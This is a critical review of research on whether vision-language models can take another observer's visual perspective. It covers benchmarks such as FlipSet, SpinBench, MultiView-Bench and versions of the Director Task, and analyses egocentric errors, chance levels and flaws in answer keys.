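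The researchers also asked what the symbol looked like to the person, since a 6 looks like a 9 from the opposite side. o3 was right 60% of the time at the smallest angles, 33% at 90 to 135 degrees and 72% near 180 degrees. All the models did badly when a question asked about both appearance and position, such as which symbol the person sees on their left. At the largest angles, GPT-4o and its smaller version were each right only 2% of the time.

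### Obstacles in the line of sight

An observer facing an object may still not see it if something blocks the view. *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the Warsaw group behind Isle-Brick-V2, tests this with two datasets, Isle-Bricks and Isle-Dots. Isle-Bricks has 100 LEGO scenes with varying numbers of figures, objects and obstacles, and the model must say whether a particular figure can see a particular object. Isle-Dots has 130 photographs of a person looking at walls with shapes on them, and the model must say how many of the shapes the person sees. Each picture also has a control question about whether the object is in the picture or how many shapes there are in total, regardless of what the observer sees.

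Twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between two answers, with the order reversed on a second run. They averaged 83% on the control questions and 54% on the perspective questions. A model's scores on the two types of question were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.10). Asking the models to reason step by step raised perspective scores by 13% on average, but it did not help GPT-4o and made Claude 3 Opus worse.

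GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were especially inaccurate when the scene had a second figure. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time with one figure, one object and one obstacle, but only 37% of the time with two figures, which suggests that it sometimes answered for the wrong figure. The subsets are small, since the whole set has only 100 scenes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy also fell, from 58% to 39%.

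Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The 3D-PC*, asked whether such failures come from poor depth perception. They built 3D models of real scenes from videos, put a green camera and a red ball into each, and rendered pictures from many positions. For the same 94 test pictures, they asked which of the two was closer and whether the green camera could "see" the ball. People had three seconds per picture. They were right 74.7% of the time about depth and 86.8% about the line of sight. (The abstract calls them "nearly perfect" at the latter, which is generous.)

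Computer vision systems showed the opposite pattern. The researchers tested 327 neural networks, most of them image classifiers, by training a simple classifier on each network's internal output. Several matched people on depth, but the best line-of-sight score was 53.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study included three vision-language models, which received the same instructions and labelled examples as the people. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52% on line of sight, and Claude 3 scored 50%. Being able to judge which of two things is closer is evidently not enough to judge whether one has a clear view of the other.

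Fine-tuning on 7,480 similar pictures brought four of the image networks up to the human level. To find out what the networks had learned, Linsley and colleagues made 100 new pictures in which the viewpoint stays fixed while the green camera and the ball move past an obstacle in small steps, so that the view between them is clear, then blocked, then clear again. Three people scored 87% on these pictures, and the best network scored 66%. Linsley and colleagues write in the abstract that the networks fell back to chance, but 66% is above chance.

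Maps of which parts of the picture influenced the networks' answers show that the networks had detected the camera and the ball. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the size and position of the two objects instead of tracing a line between them. The drop in scores is better evidence that the networks did not trace a line than that they used size and position, and Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine exactly how the networks used the objects. The experiment did not fine-tune any vision-language models, but it gives a good reason to test any trained model on scenes arranged differently from its training pictures.

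### Judging what people want and what they see

Models can seem to understand people well without being able to take their viewpoint. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, gave 37 models two sets of questions. One set used 100 pictures of social situations to ask about people's intentions. The other had 241 questions based on Piaget's three mountains task, with drink cans in place of the mountains and a doll as the observer. Every model beat chance on the intention questions, and GPT-4o came close to human performance, but no model beat chance (about 29%) on questions about the doll's view.

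Larger models were better at judging intentions but no better at judging views, and scores on the two sets were unrelated. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge intentions from general knowledge about behaviour, without simulating anyone's viewpoint. They also suggest that models of this design may be incapable of perspective-taking.

The comparison is not quite fair, as the researchers partly concede. The intention questions use everyday scenes of a kind common in training data, while the view questions use bare arrangements of cans. The human baseline is also high because the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants got right. Still, the models' scores on the doll's view were significantly below chance, which unfamiliar pictures cannot fully explain.

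### Visibility and gaze in newer models

These models may be able to learn perspective-taking, despite suggestions that they cannot. In *SpatialToM*, Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models in November 2026 on scenes from a household simulator, where one agent watches another. For some questions, the model must pick out an object that the other agent can see, or one that an obstacle hides from that agent. Others use mirrored pictures or different viewpoints to test whether the model keeps left and right consistent from the other agent's position.

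| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility (73 questions) | 82% | 75% | 53% | 59% |
| Obstacles (66 questions) | 71% | 65% | 48% | 45% |
| Change of reference frame (100 questions) | 84% | 77% | 56% | 34% |

The visibility and obstacle questions each have several wrong options, so chance is below 50%. Gemini and Astra clearly have some ability to answer them, but they still make mistakes on questions that a person looking carefully would probably find easy. The three closed models did no worse on questions that require a change of reference frame than on visibility questions, whereas people find judging left and right from another position harder than judging visibility. The tasks differ in format, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that visibility is the part models have already mastered.

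Yin and colleagues also had the models write a structured description of the scene before answering. This lowered the obstacle score for all four models, but for three of them the drop was a single question out of 66.

Giving Astra a written record of the true layout, including the positions of the objects and cameras, made a bigger difference. On samples of 20 questions per task, its score rose from 75% to 95% for visibility, from 65% to 85% for obstacles, and from 75% to 100% for the change of reference frame. A hint barely helped in the LEGO experiment, but it gave only the figure's heading, and the models were much older. Astra can evidently work out most of the answers once it has the geometry, so many of its errors probably come from misreading the geometry in the picture.

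Photographs of real people add a complication because people can move their eyes without turning their heads. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which a person's head sometimes pointed at what they were looking at and sometimes elsewhere. Models did much worse than humans, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head instead of the eyes. A small fine-tuning experiment with a vision model suggested that the cause is a lack of suitable training data rather than the models' design. Tests with LEGO figures cannot reveal this weakness, since the figures look wherever their heads point. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) extends this testing with a benchmark on identifying what a person is looking at and how people's gazes relate to one another.

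*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tests models from early 2026 and before on true-or-false claims about photographs. Most of the claims are about what the camera shows, but 21 are about what one person knows about another's view, such as whether Bob knows that Alice cannot see a card. GPT-4o got 20 of these right, GPT-5 got 18, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 17 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14. Two-thirds of these 21 claims are true, so always answering "true" would also get 14 right. Twenty-one claims are too few to rank the models reliably.

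### When nobody asks what the other person sees

The questions in all these tests are explicitly about someone's view, but in ordinary conversation, the listener has to consider the speaker's view without being prompted. For example, a speaker on the far side of a set of shelves who asks for "the leftmost star" cannot mean a star hidden from them.

Prunty and colleagues tested this with the Director Task, which psychologists use with adults. The model is shown a grid of 16 compartments and must pick the object that a person standing behind the grid asks for. Some compartments have opaque backs, which hide their contents from that person. On requests that used position words from the person's own viewpoint, o3 was right an estimated 97% of the time when no object hidden from the person fitted the description, and 37% when one did. For o4-mini, the figures were 66% and 17%. The pattern was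 similar when the researchers described the grid in text and labelled the blocked compartments, so errors in reading the image cannot explain it.

GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in a small demonstration by Yin and colleagues. In each of two videos, two objects go into separate cabinets, and a partner sees only one of them being put away. Each agent must then fetch one object without communicating, and the partner will go to the cabinet it saw being used. Astra correctly answered where the partner would go in both videos, but when asked for a plan, it chose the same cabinet both times. In one video, that was the cabinet the partner would go to.

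## Answering from the camera's view by default

GPT-4o's score of 19% on left-right questions about people facing the viewer suggests that it makes egocentric errors, answering from the camera's position instead of the reference observer's. A single wrong answer cannot show this pattern, because a model guessing between left and right would also pick the camera's side half the time.

Researchers instead look for patterns across many questions. The score may be well below chance, or the wrong answers may mostly match the camera's view even though other wrong answers were available. Accuracy may also fall as the observer's viewing direction differs more from the camera's. Each pattern can have other causes, so the evidence that a model is answering from the camera's view is stronger when the model shows more than one.

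Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, found an unusually clean example in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small and now old open model. When a figure faced roughly the same way as the camera, the model got every question right. When the figure faced the opposite way, it got every question wrong. Its total was 50%, the same as a guesser's. On everyday photographs, it was right 83% of the time when the two views agreed and 14% when they conflicted. (The photograph set is small. Its percentages fit 12 questions of the first kind and 36 of the second.)

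Models can also fail in ways other than answering from the camera's view. In *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems*, Leonard, Woodard and Murray (2024) showed GPT-4o images of a figure at eight headings, with either a cube beside it or a written character to read. When the figure's direction differed from the camera's by 90 or 135 degrees, GPT-4o tended to give the same answer, such as "left" or "6", whatever the image showed. The researchers attributed this to uncertainty.

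But when Leonard and colleagues stopped listing the possible characters, GPT-4o often answered "E" or "0" at around 90 degrees. An M or a W lying on its side looks like an E from the camera, and they think a sideways 6 or 9 looks like a 0. So the model may have been reading from the camera's view all along, but the earlier tests couldn't detect this because they offered only 6 and 9 or M and W, not "E" or "0".

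### How accuracy changes with the angle

Lee and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the angle between the directions the camera and the observer face. They built 60 scenes and rendered each from 20 evenly spaced camera positions around it. At 0 degrees, the camera and the observer face the same way, and at 180 degrees, the observer faces the camera. The models they compared answered left-right questions almost perfectly near 0 degrees but got rapidly worse as the angle grew. The researchers' own method, which works out the observer's view from a rough 3D model of the scene, stayed accurate at every angle, so the questions were answerable.

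A purely egocentric model always answers from the camera's view, so its accuracy on left-right questions can be calculated. Suppose an object lies at an angle β clockwise from the observer's heading, and the camera's heading is θ anticlockwise from the observer's. The object is on the observer's right if sin β is positive, and on the right of the picture if sin(β + θ) is positive (ignoring small effects of perspective). The model is correct when the two signs agree. If objects are spread evenly around the observer, this happens with probability 1 − θ/180 for θ between 0 and 180 degrees, so accuracy falls from 100% at 0 degrees to 50% at 90 and 0% at 180.

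A model that guesses and one that answers from the camera's view both average 50% over the full circle, as with the sofa's four headings. They are easy to tell apart on a graph of accuracy against angle, because only the guesser's accuracy is the same at every angle.

The models also had trouble with questions about which of two things is closer to the observer, especially at the largest offsets. The observer's heading doesn't affect the answers, since turning on the spot doesn't change any distances. The models probably compared distances from the camera instead. The thing nearer to the camera is usually also nearer to the observer when the camera looks over the observer's shoulder, but it is usually farther from the observer when the camera looks from the far side.

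A drop in accuracy at larger angles is weaker evidence that a model answers from the camera's view when the question is open-ended. Prunty and colleagues asked models what a 6, a 9 or a similar symbol on the floor looked like to a person in the picture. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% at the smallest angles between the camera's view and the person's to 7% at the largest, which is roughly what we would expect if the model read the symbol from the camera's position.

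GPT-4o did the reverse, scoring 31% at the smallest angles and 54% at the largest. It could read the symbols, identifying 91% of them when asked only what was in the image, so it seems to have changed answers that needed no changing. Perhaps the instructions encouraged this by warning the models that a 6 may look like a 9 from another angle.

Accuracy can also fall as the viewing angle changes more, even when there is no other observer. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test of spatial memory in which the test taker sees a landscape and must pick it out of four pictures taken from a new direction. Colours and textures also change, so matching the pictures by appearance doesn't work. The test has 20 questions for each angle.

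| Change of camera direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observer | 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| All 16 models | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% |

At 135 degrees the models scored below the 25% expected by chance, so something misled them. Frey suspects that they matched the landscape to its mirror image, which partly works for a half-turn. They can't have been ignoring another person's left and right, because the pictures contain no one whose perspective they could take. A general difficulty in relating one view to another may also explain some of the decline that Lee and colleagues found, but that difficulty alone would lower scores on a two-choice question towards 50%, not towards zero.

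### Scores below chance, and what guessing would give

Lee and colleagues also tested models on two other sets of left-right questions. One uses 300 pictures rendered from randomly chosen camera positions. The other uses everyday photographs from *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hand-written questions about 3D space. GPT-4o scored 2.01% on the photographs. Lee and colleagues put chance at 50%, since each question has two options.

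But chance is lower than that under their scoring rule, which they adopted from Ma and colleagues. The model answers each question once for every order of the options, and gets credit only if it is right every time. A two-option question has two orders, so a model that guesses at random gets credit a quarter of the time, and one that always picks the first option never does. The first three rows of the table show what simple strategies would score under this rule.

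| Strategy or model | Rendered scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Always the first option | 0% | 0% |
| Always the camera's side | about 50% | 0% if the views always conflict |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 55.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 2.0% |

The scores on the rendered scenes are well above chance, although Lee and colleagues describe them as hovering around it. They are closer to what a model would get by always answering from the camera's view.

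Most of the scores on the photographs look low compared with 50%, but not compared with the corrected chance level. Gemini 2.0 Flash did exactly as well as guessing, so we can't tell much from its score about how it chose. The exception is GPT-4o, whose score is consistent with 7 correct answers out of 349, far below even the corrected chance level. A habit of picking the first option would also give a score near zero, but GPT-4o got 41% on the rendered scenes under the same rule, so it had no such habit there. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o answered from the camera's view almost every time, and that the two views conflict in nearly all of these photographs.

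All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

### FlipSet: what the monkey sees on the card

FlipSet, the test that *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* introduced in February 2026, makes it possible to identify egocentric errors one by one. Each picture shows a white card with black characters on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the opposite side. The model must say what the monkey sees on the card. It has four options:

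- "18", the answer the researchers count as correct
- "81", the camera's view
- "78", which resembles the correct answer
- "87", an unrelated string

There are 28 items, from single letters and two-digit numbers to strings like "W819". Each appears with its options in 12 different orders, which makes 336 questions per model. The researchers tested 103 open models with between 1 and 90 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a common measure of its size.)

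| Answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Camera's view | 75.88% |
| Correct | 8.96% |
| Resembles the correct answer | 8.29% |
| Unrelated | 5.30% |
| Invalid or empty | 1.57% |

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, the median model scored 5.36% and the best scored 33.9%, where chance is 25%. Answers that reproduced the camera's view made up 75.88% of all answers. Since 91.04% of all answers were wrong, they made up about 83% of errors. The abstract gives their share of errors as roughly three-quarters, which somewhat understates the bias.

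The models fail in different ways, which the averages don't show. The GLM model was almost entirely egocentric, giving the camera's view 99.4% of the time and the correct answer 0.6% of the time. XVERSE was right 22.9% of the time and gave the camera's view 24.2% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

Falcon and OmniLMM had odder results, exactly 25% correct and 50% egocentric, which are the scores a model would get by always answering "A". In the researchers' list of 12 layouts, the camera's view comes first in six and never comes last, although they write that each type of answer appears equally often in each position. This imbalance inflates the egocentric share for any model that prefers early options, but it cannot explain an average of 76%, because always choosing "A" would give the camera's view only half the time.

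### A card lying flat or standing up

A more serious problem is that FlipSet's answer key doesn't match the scene. The answer scored as correct is the string rotated 180 degrees in its own plane, which is what someone across a table sees when a card lies flat between them. But in FlipSet the card stands upright on the floor and the monkey faces its back, so the monkey would see either no characters, if the card is opaque, or their mirror image, if they show through.

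| On the card | After a half-turn (scored as correct) | From behind, if it shows through |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18, with a mirrored 1 |
| q | b | p |
| d | p | b |
| pond | puod | bnoq |

The two readings give the same answer for "81", the researchers' main example, but different answers for most of the letters. In one sample answer, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat describes a "q" as looking like a "p" from the opposite side. That is correct for a see-through card, but the answer counts as an error.

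Few models can have consistently chosen the mirror image, because it would normally count as a wrong answer other than the camera's view, and those are rare. Most models repeated what was on the card. This may not have been a failure to take the monkey's perspective, because a model that notices the monkey is behind an opaque card has no correct option to choose, and "81" is at least what is written on the card. The researchers report no human scores, which would have shown whether people find the question confusing, as the geometry suggests they would.

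### Do models have the parts but fail to combine them?

The FlipSet researchers draw a larger conclusion from a follow-up with 24 of the models. Besides the question about the monkey's view, these models answered a simple visibility question and a question about rotating the string with no observer involved. The argument goes as follows:

1. Models recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, since they score 90.4% on the visibility question.
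2. They can rotate strings to some extent, since they score 26.1% on the rotation question.
3. If they could combine the two abilities, their score on the monkey's view would be close to the product of the other two scores.
4. They average only 10.3%, and 22 of the 24 models fall short of their own product.
5. They therefore have the component abilities but cannot integrate them.

The visibility score is high, but it may not measure much. The monkey is on the far side of the card in every scene, so the correct answer may well always be the same. A model could then score well by giving that answer every time.

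The rotation score is the weakest support for the argument, because 26.1% is barely above the 25% expected by chance. The researchers note that 16 of the 24 models scored above chance on rotation but not on the monkey's view. However, about half of any group of guessers would score above 25% by luck, so 16 is not striking. The argument depends mainly on the few models that did much better than chance, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B (50.5%) and InternVL2.5-38B (51.4%).

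Both models scored 100% on visibility, so the researchers expected them to score about 50.5% and 51.4% on the monkey's view. They scored 33.9% and 31.0%. But the researchers calculated the expected scores by counting every correct rotation answer as a sign of ability, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

Suppose a model can rotate a share m of the strings and guesses among the four options for the rest. Its rotation score s is then m + (1 − m)/4, so m = (4s − 1)/3. This gives an m of 34% for Qwen and 35% for InternVL. Now suppose that on the monkey question, the model picks the camera's view whenever it cannot rotate the string. It then gets no answers right by chance, so its expected score is m. Qwen's actual score matches this almost exactly, and InternVL's is only 4 points lower.

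On these assumptions, almost no failure of integration remains to be explained. But the assumptions could be wrong. If models that failed to rotate a string usually repeated it unrotated, their rotation scores would include few lucky guesses, and the original shortfall would remain. The researchers report only accuracy for the rotation question, so a breakdown of its errors would help settle this.

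They also found that scores on rotation and on the monkey's view were strongly correlated across models (r = 0.746), and concluded that rotation is necessary for this kind of perspective-taking. The correlation cannot show this, because better models tend to do better on many tasks, and the two questions share the same strings and the same kind of scored answer. Nor does the lack of correlation between visibility and the monkey's view (r = 0.010) show that those abilities are independent, because most models scored near the top on visibility and had little room to differ.

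The argument is further weakened because the card is upright, so the camera's view and the monkey's do not differ by a half-turn in the plane. A model that can rotate strings could therefore be correct not to do so here.

FlipSet is good evidence that many open models repeat the camera's view when asked for someone else's. It only weakly supports the researchers' claim that current models lack the mechanisms to connect social awareness with spatial operations, because it tested no proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, and many of the 103 models it did test were already old when it came out.

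### What written reasoning changes

The FlipSet researchers also write that asking models to reason step by step does not reduce the bias and often makes it worse. They report no scores comparing answers with and without such reasoning, only sample answers from three models. In one, deepseek-vl2 writes that the monkey is looking at the back of the card but that "the number doesn't change". In another, OpenFlamingo-9B turns each letter of "nod" correctly but does not reverse their order, so it answers "uop" instead of "pou". The samples show several ways the reasoning can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether the models would have done better without it.

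Leonard and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with and without instructions to work out which way the person was looking, find the cube's side in the picture, and swap left and right if the person faced the camera. The instructions greatly improved its answers for people facing the camera directly, but not at angles between 90 and 180 degrees. This is partly because the instructions contain no rule for a person standing side-on. But at 135 degrees, swapping sides still gives the right answer for a cube directly beside the person, so the model was probably also failing to recognise that the person was turned towards the camera.

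Frey tried six sets of instructions on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, including one to imagine the landscape from above and one to rotate it mentally. The model's accuracy on the 80 questions with a changed viewpoint ranged from 13.8% to 23.8%, always below chance. It scored lowest when Frey simply told it that the viewpoint had changed.

### Newer models and a block that the director cannot see

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models, including proprietary ones, in August 2026. Their test covers what another observer can see rather than left and right, but it is better than FlipSet at distinguishing a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but doesn't use it.

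The test is a simplified version of the Director Task described earlier. Each of the 12 scenes shows coloured blocks of different sizes on a table, with a partition that hides one block from the director on the far side. If the director asks for "the largest block" and the largest one is hidden, the correct choice is the largest block the director can see, and picking the hidden one is the egocentric error.

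In separate prompts, the researchers asked which blocks the director could see and which block to move. In a third prompt, they asked both questions in that order. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 12.

| Model | What can the director see? | Which block to move? | Which block to move, after the question about sight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
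| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When asked only which block to move, without written reasoning, the models chose the hidden one 77.8% of the time. Failure to perceive the blocks or follow the instructions cannot explain this. Zhang and colleagues removed the partition in one control and moved the director to the model's side of the table in another, so that the director could mean the largest block of all. The seven models tested on these controls got at least 11 of 12 right in each.

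People make the same kind of mistake, though less often. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, adults reached for an object the other person couldn't see on 24% of trials, and children aged about six did so on 52%.

Several of these models evidently had the knowledge they needed but did not use it until a question prompted them to. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct just by first answering what the director could see. Models like this one answer from the camera's view by default but can take another view when prompted. The same prompt barely helped Claude Opus 4.7 and did nothing for GPT-5.4, although both had answered the separate question about the director's view correctly in most scenes.

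## Which step of the viewpoint change fails

Gemini 3.5 Flash could identify which blocks the director could see but did not use this information until prompted. Other models may fail at an earlier step. Answering "What is on my right if I sit on the sofa?" takes at least five steps, and each can fail in a different way.

| Step | Failure on the sofa question | How to test the step alone |
|---|---|---|
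| Find the reference observer | The model uses the armchair instead | Ask it to mark the sofa |
| Read the facing direction | It takes the sofa to face the wall | Ask only which way the sofa faces |
| Locate the other things | It puts the lamp on the wrong side of the picture | Ask where the lamp is from the camera |
| Transform | It keeps the camera's left and right | Describe the layout in words, then ask for the sitter's view |
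| Put the result into words | It works out "left" but answers "right" | Ask the same thing in several wordings |

The LEGO experiments cover two of these steps. Models mostly located objects well from the camera's position, and a second figure in the scene sometimes led them to answer for the wrong observer. Errors in the facing direction and errors in the transformation are harder to tell apart, because either can make a model place the lamp on the wrong side.

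### SpinBench: from one object to a whole scene

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, arranged 51 tasks so that simple ones about a single object lead up to perspective-taking with several. The tasks fall into seven categories:

- recognising the same object from different angles
- saying where one object lies relative to another
- saying which way an object moved
- saying which way it turned
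- picking the picture that shows it from a named side
- picking the picture that shows it after a stated turn (mental rotation)
- perspective-taking, which means either picking the picture taken from a new position or saying how two objects would be arranged from there

In the last category, the new position is the left, right or back of the scene. The model doesn't have to infer which way anyone is facing, so this category tests the transformation largely in isolation.

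People got 91.2% of the 2,739 questions right. The 43 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between about 45% and 78.5%. GPT-5 scored highest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.2%) and the open model InternVL3-38B (72.6%). The table gives scores as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level and negative scores are below chance.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-38B | People |
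|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different car among four | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Left or right of another object | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Did the object move left or right? | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Did the car turn clockwise? | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Household object from the back | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Household object from the left or right | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
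| Mental rotation of a car | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Pick the scene from a new position | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Relation from the back | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the original relation stated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Relation from the left or right | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| The same, with the original relation stated | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The models could recognise objects and describe a picture from the camera's viewpoint, but they had trouble with rotation, even when the picture contained only one object. Nearly all of them performed close to chance when asked whether a car had turned clockwise as seen from above, a question that people answered perfectly. This task involves no other observer, so ignoring one cannot be the cause of the errors.

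The last four rows show that the transformation itself is also a problem. In the "stated" versions, the prompt gives the relation in the original view, for instance that a can is closer than a box, so the model doesn't need the picture. It only has to work out which object would be on the left when viewed from the left side of the scene. GPT-5 still got about 24% of these questions wrong, compared with 31% when it had to read the relation from the picture, so most of its errors would evidently remain even if it saw everything correctly.

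The view from the back is easier because near and far swap. From the side, near and far become left and right, and which becomes which depends on the side. Prunty and colleagues saw a similar pattern in o3 and o4-mini, which handled a half-turn better than intermediate angles. Weaker models failed even the swap. About four in ten scored below chance on the view from the back when the prompt stated the relation, and four of them were right less than 10% of the time. Presumably they made an egocentric error in the text alone, by repeating the stated relation.

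Another task separates detecting a turn from reporting it in the right frame of reference. Two photographs show a person's face before and after a turn, and the question asks which way the person turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time for the viewer's left and right but only about 17% for the person's, so it clearly detected the turn but usually failed to report it from the person's perspective. GPT-5 did well on both (81% for the viewer's and 78% for the person's). People did better with the person's left and right (about 80%) than with the viewer's (about 62%). Their lower score on the viewer's version suggests that the wording confused them, although the questions defined the frame.

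### Wording, model size and human response times

To test the wording step, Zhang and colleagues rephrased questions about ordinary left-right, near-far and front-behind relations. They counted a model as consistent on a pair of equivalent questions if it got both right or both wrong. GPT-5 was consistent on 97.1% of pairs and the least consistent model on 11.1%. Random guessing would average 50% on two-option questions, so 11.1% suggests a habit such as always answering "left", which is right for one question in the pair and wrong for the other. Wording explains little of the leading models' trouble with new viewpoints, at least when they are this consistent about the original one.

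Larger models did better overall, but not on every step. They were steadily better at describing relations within a picture. The smallest models were near chance at recognising an object from different angles, while many with 7 billion parameters or more were nearly perfect. But the six InternVL3 models, from 1 to 38 billion parameters, all scored between −0.07 and 0.05 on the turning car task.

Three small models trained for spatial reasoning also answered with written reasoning. Cosmos-Reason1-7B improved the most, from 0.00 to 0.60 on the view from the back with the relation stated, but only from 0.17 to 0.27 on the views from the sides. Written reasoning seems to help more with a simple swap than with a quarter-turn.

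Tasks that took people longer tended to be harder for models (r = −0.54 between human response time and model accuracy across the 51 tasks). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the test captures difficulties that people and models share. This is only partly true, because the correlation accounts for about 29% of the variation, and people and models differ greatly on the turning car.

### MultiView-Bench: axes drawn in the scene

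A model that misreads headings should do better if the picture shows the directions. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2026) drew them as coloured rods in *MultiView-Bench*, with red for X, green for Y and blue for Z. The model sees several pictures of the same objects and must say, for each axis, whether one object lies in the positive direction from another, in the negative direction, or level with it. The chance of guessing all three axes correctly is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. The axes are fixed to the world, so the test doesn't involve an observer's left or right, but the model still has to describe positions using directions other than the camera's.

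The researchers broke the task into four steps: identifying the objects, describing their positions within the picture, working out which way each axis points in depth, and combining the results. They conclude that models manage the first two steps and fail at the third. They base this on sample answers rather than a score for each step, but a second version of the test supports it. This version replaces the six slanted views with three flat ones from the front, side and top, each showing only two axes, so models don't have to work out which way any axis points in depth.

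| Model | Slanted views | Flat views | Flat, axes turned 135° | Flat, axes turned 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 64% | 40% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54% | 83% | 59% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% | 83% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 84% | 66% | 82% |

All six models did better with flat views. The older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored below chance when the axes were turned to point opposite to their usual directions, which would happen if the models assumed the textbook directions and ignored the rods. The newer models did almost as well with a half-turn as with no turn, but lost 17 to 24 points at 135 degrees. Slanted axes may also be harder for people to use, but the comparison has no human scores.

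Simplifying the layout did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56% when the second object could be anywhere, but 40% when it lay on one of the axes. This may be because an object on one axis is level with the first object along the other two, and the model has to recognise that they are exactly level.

GPT-5's score rose from 49% to 61% when a planning program chose up to six viewpoints, one at a time, and could concentrate on one or two axes in each.

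### Asking a model to draw the observer's axes

Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested heading more directly in *LeRF*. A model receives a picture of a person and must give the coordinates of four points: an origin on the person and the tips of three arrows pointing to the person's front, left and up. The test separates finding the person from reading their heading, because a model can place the origin correctly and still get the arrows wrong.

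Qwen3.5-9B, with no special training, placed the origin acceptably in 91.63% of 7,273 views of people. It got all three arrows within 15 degrees in 1.11% of those views, and within 30 degrees in 4.43%. On 954 views of objects, it placed the origin acceptably in 70.34% and got all three arrows within 15 degrees in 0.52%.

The output format probably explains much of the failure, so the model may have a better idea of which way people face than the result suggests. Suppose the camera is level with a person standing upright. The arrows for the person's front and left then both run sideways in the picture, and each can point left or right, which gives four possible layouts. A model that understood the format and guessed the heading at random would be right about a quarter of the time.

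Orientation is hard to estimate in real footage. Even OrientAnything-V2, a program built for the task, got all three arrows within 30 degrees in only 45% of the views. Still, a score of 4.43% looks too low for a model that draws valid arrows and only misjudges the person's heading. A model that habitually drew the front arrow diagonally, as in a textbook diagram of three axes, could score this low whichever way the person was facing.

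Results from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B give another reason to doubt that the arrows measure only how well a model reads headings. Although it did better on the arrows than the 9B model (6.87% within 15 degrees), the 9B model scored higher, 48% to 42%, on the orientation questions in 3DSRBench, which ask for answers in words. The 4B model was also much worse on the origin (20.45%). A fairer test would show each person with eight arrows already drawn and ask which one matches the facing direction.

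### Misread, unused or lost on the way

These failures have three possible explanations, and they predict different things:

- **The model misreads orientation.** It should then fail questions about heading alone, and improve a good deal when told the heading.
- **The model reads orientation but does not use it.** It should then answer the heading question correctly and still get the sitter's left wrong. A reminder might help, but better pictures would not.
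- **The language part loses the information.** A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers and produces the answer. If the loss happens in the language model, the heading should be recoverable from the encoder's numbers even when the answer is wrong, and retraining only the language model should help.

The last explanation is compatible with the first, since it says where the misreading occurs.

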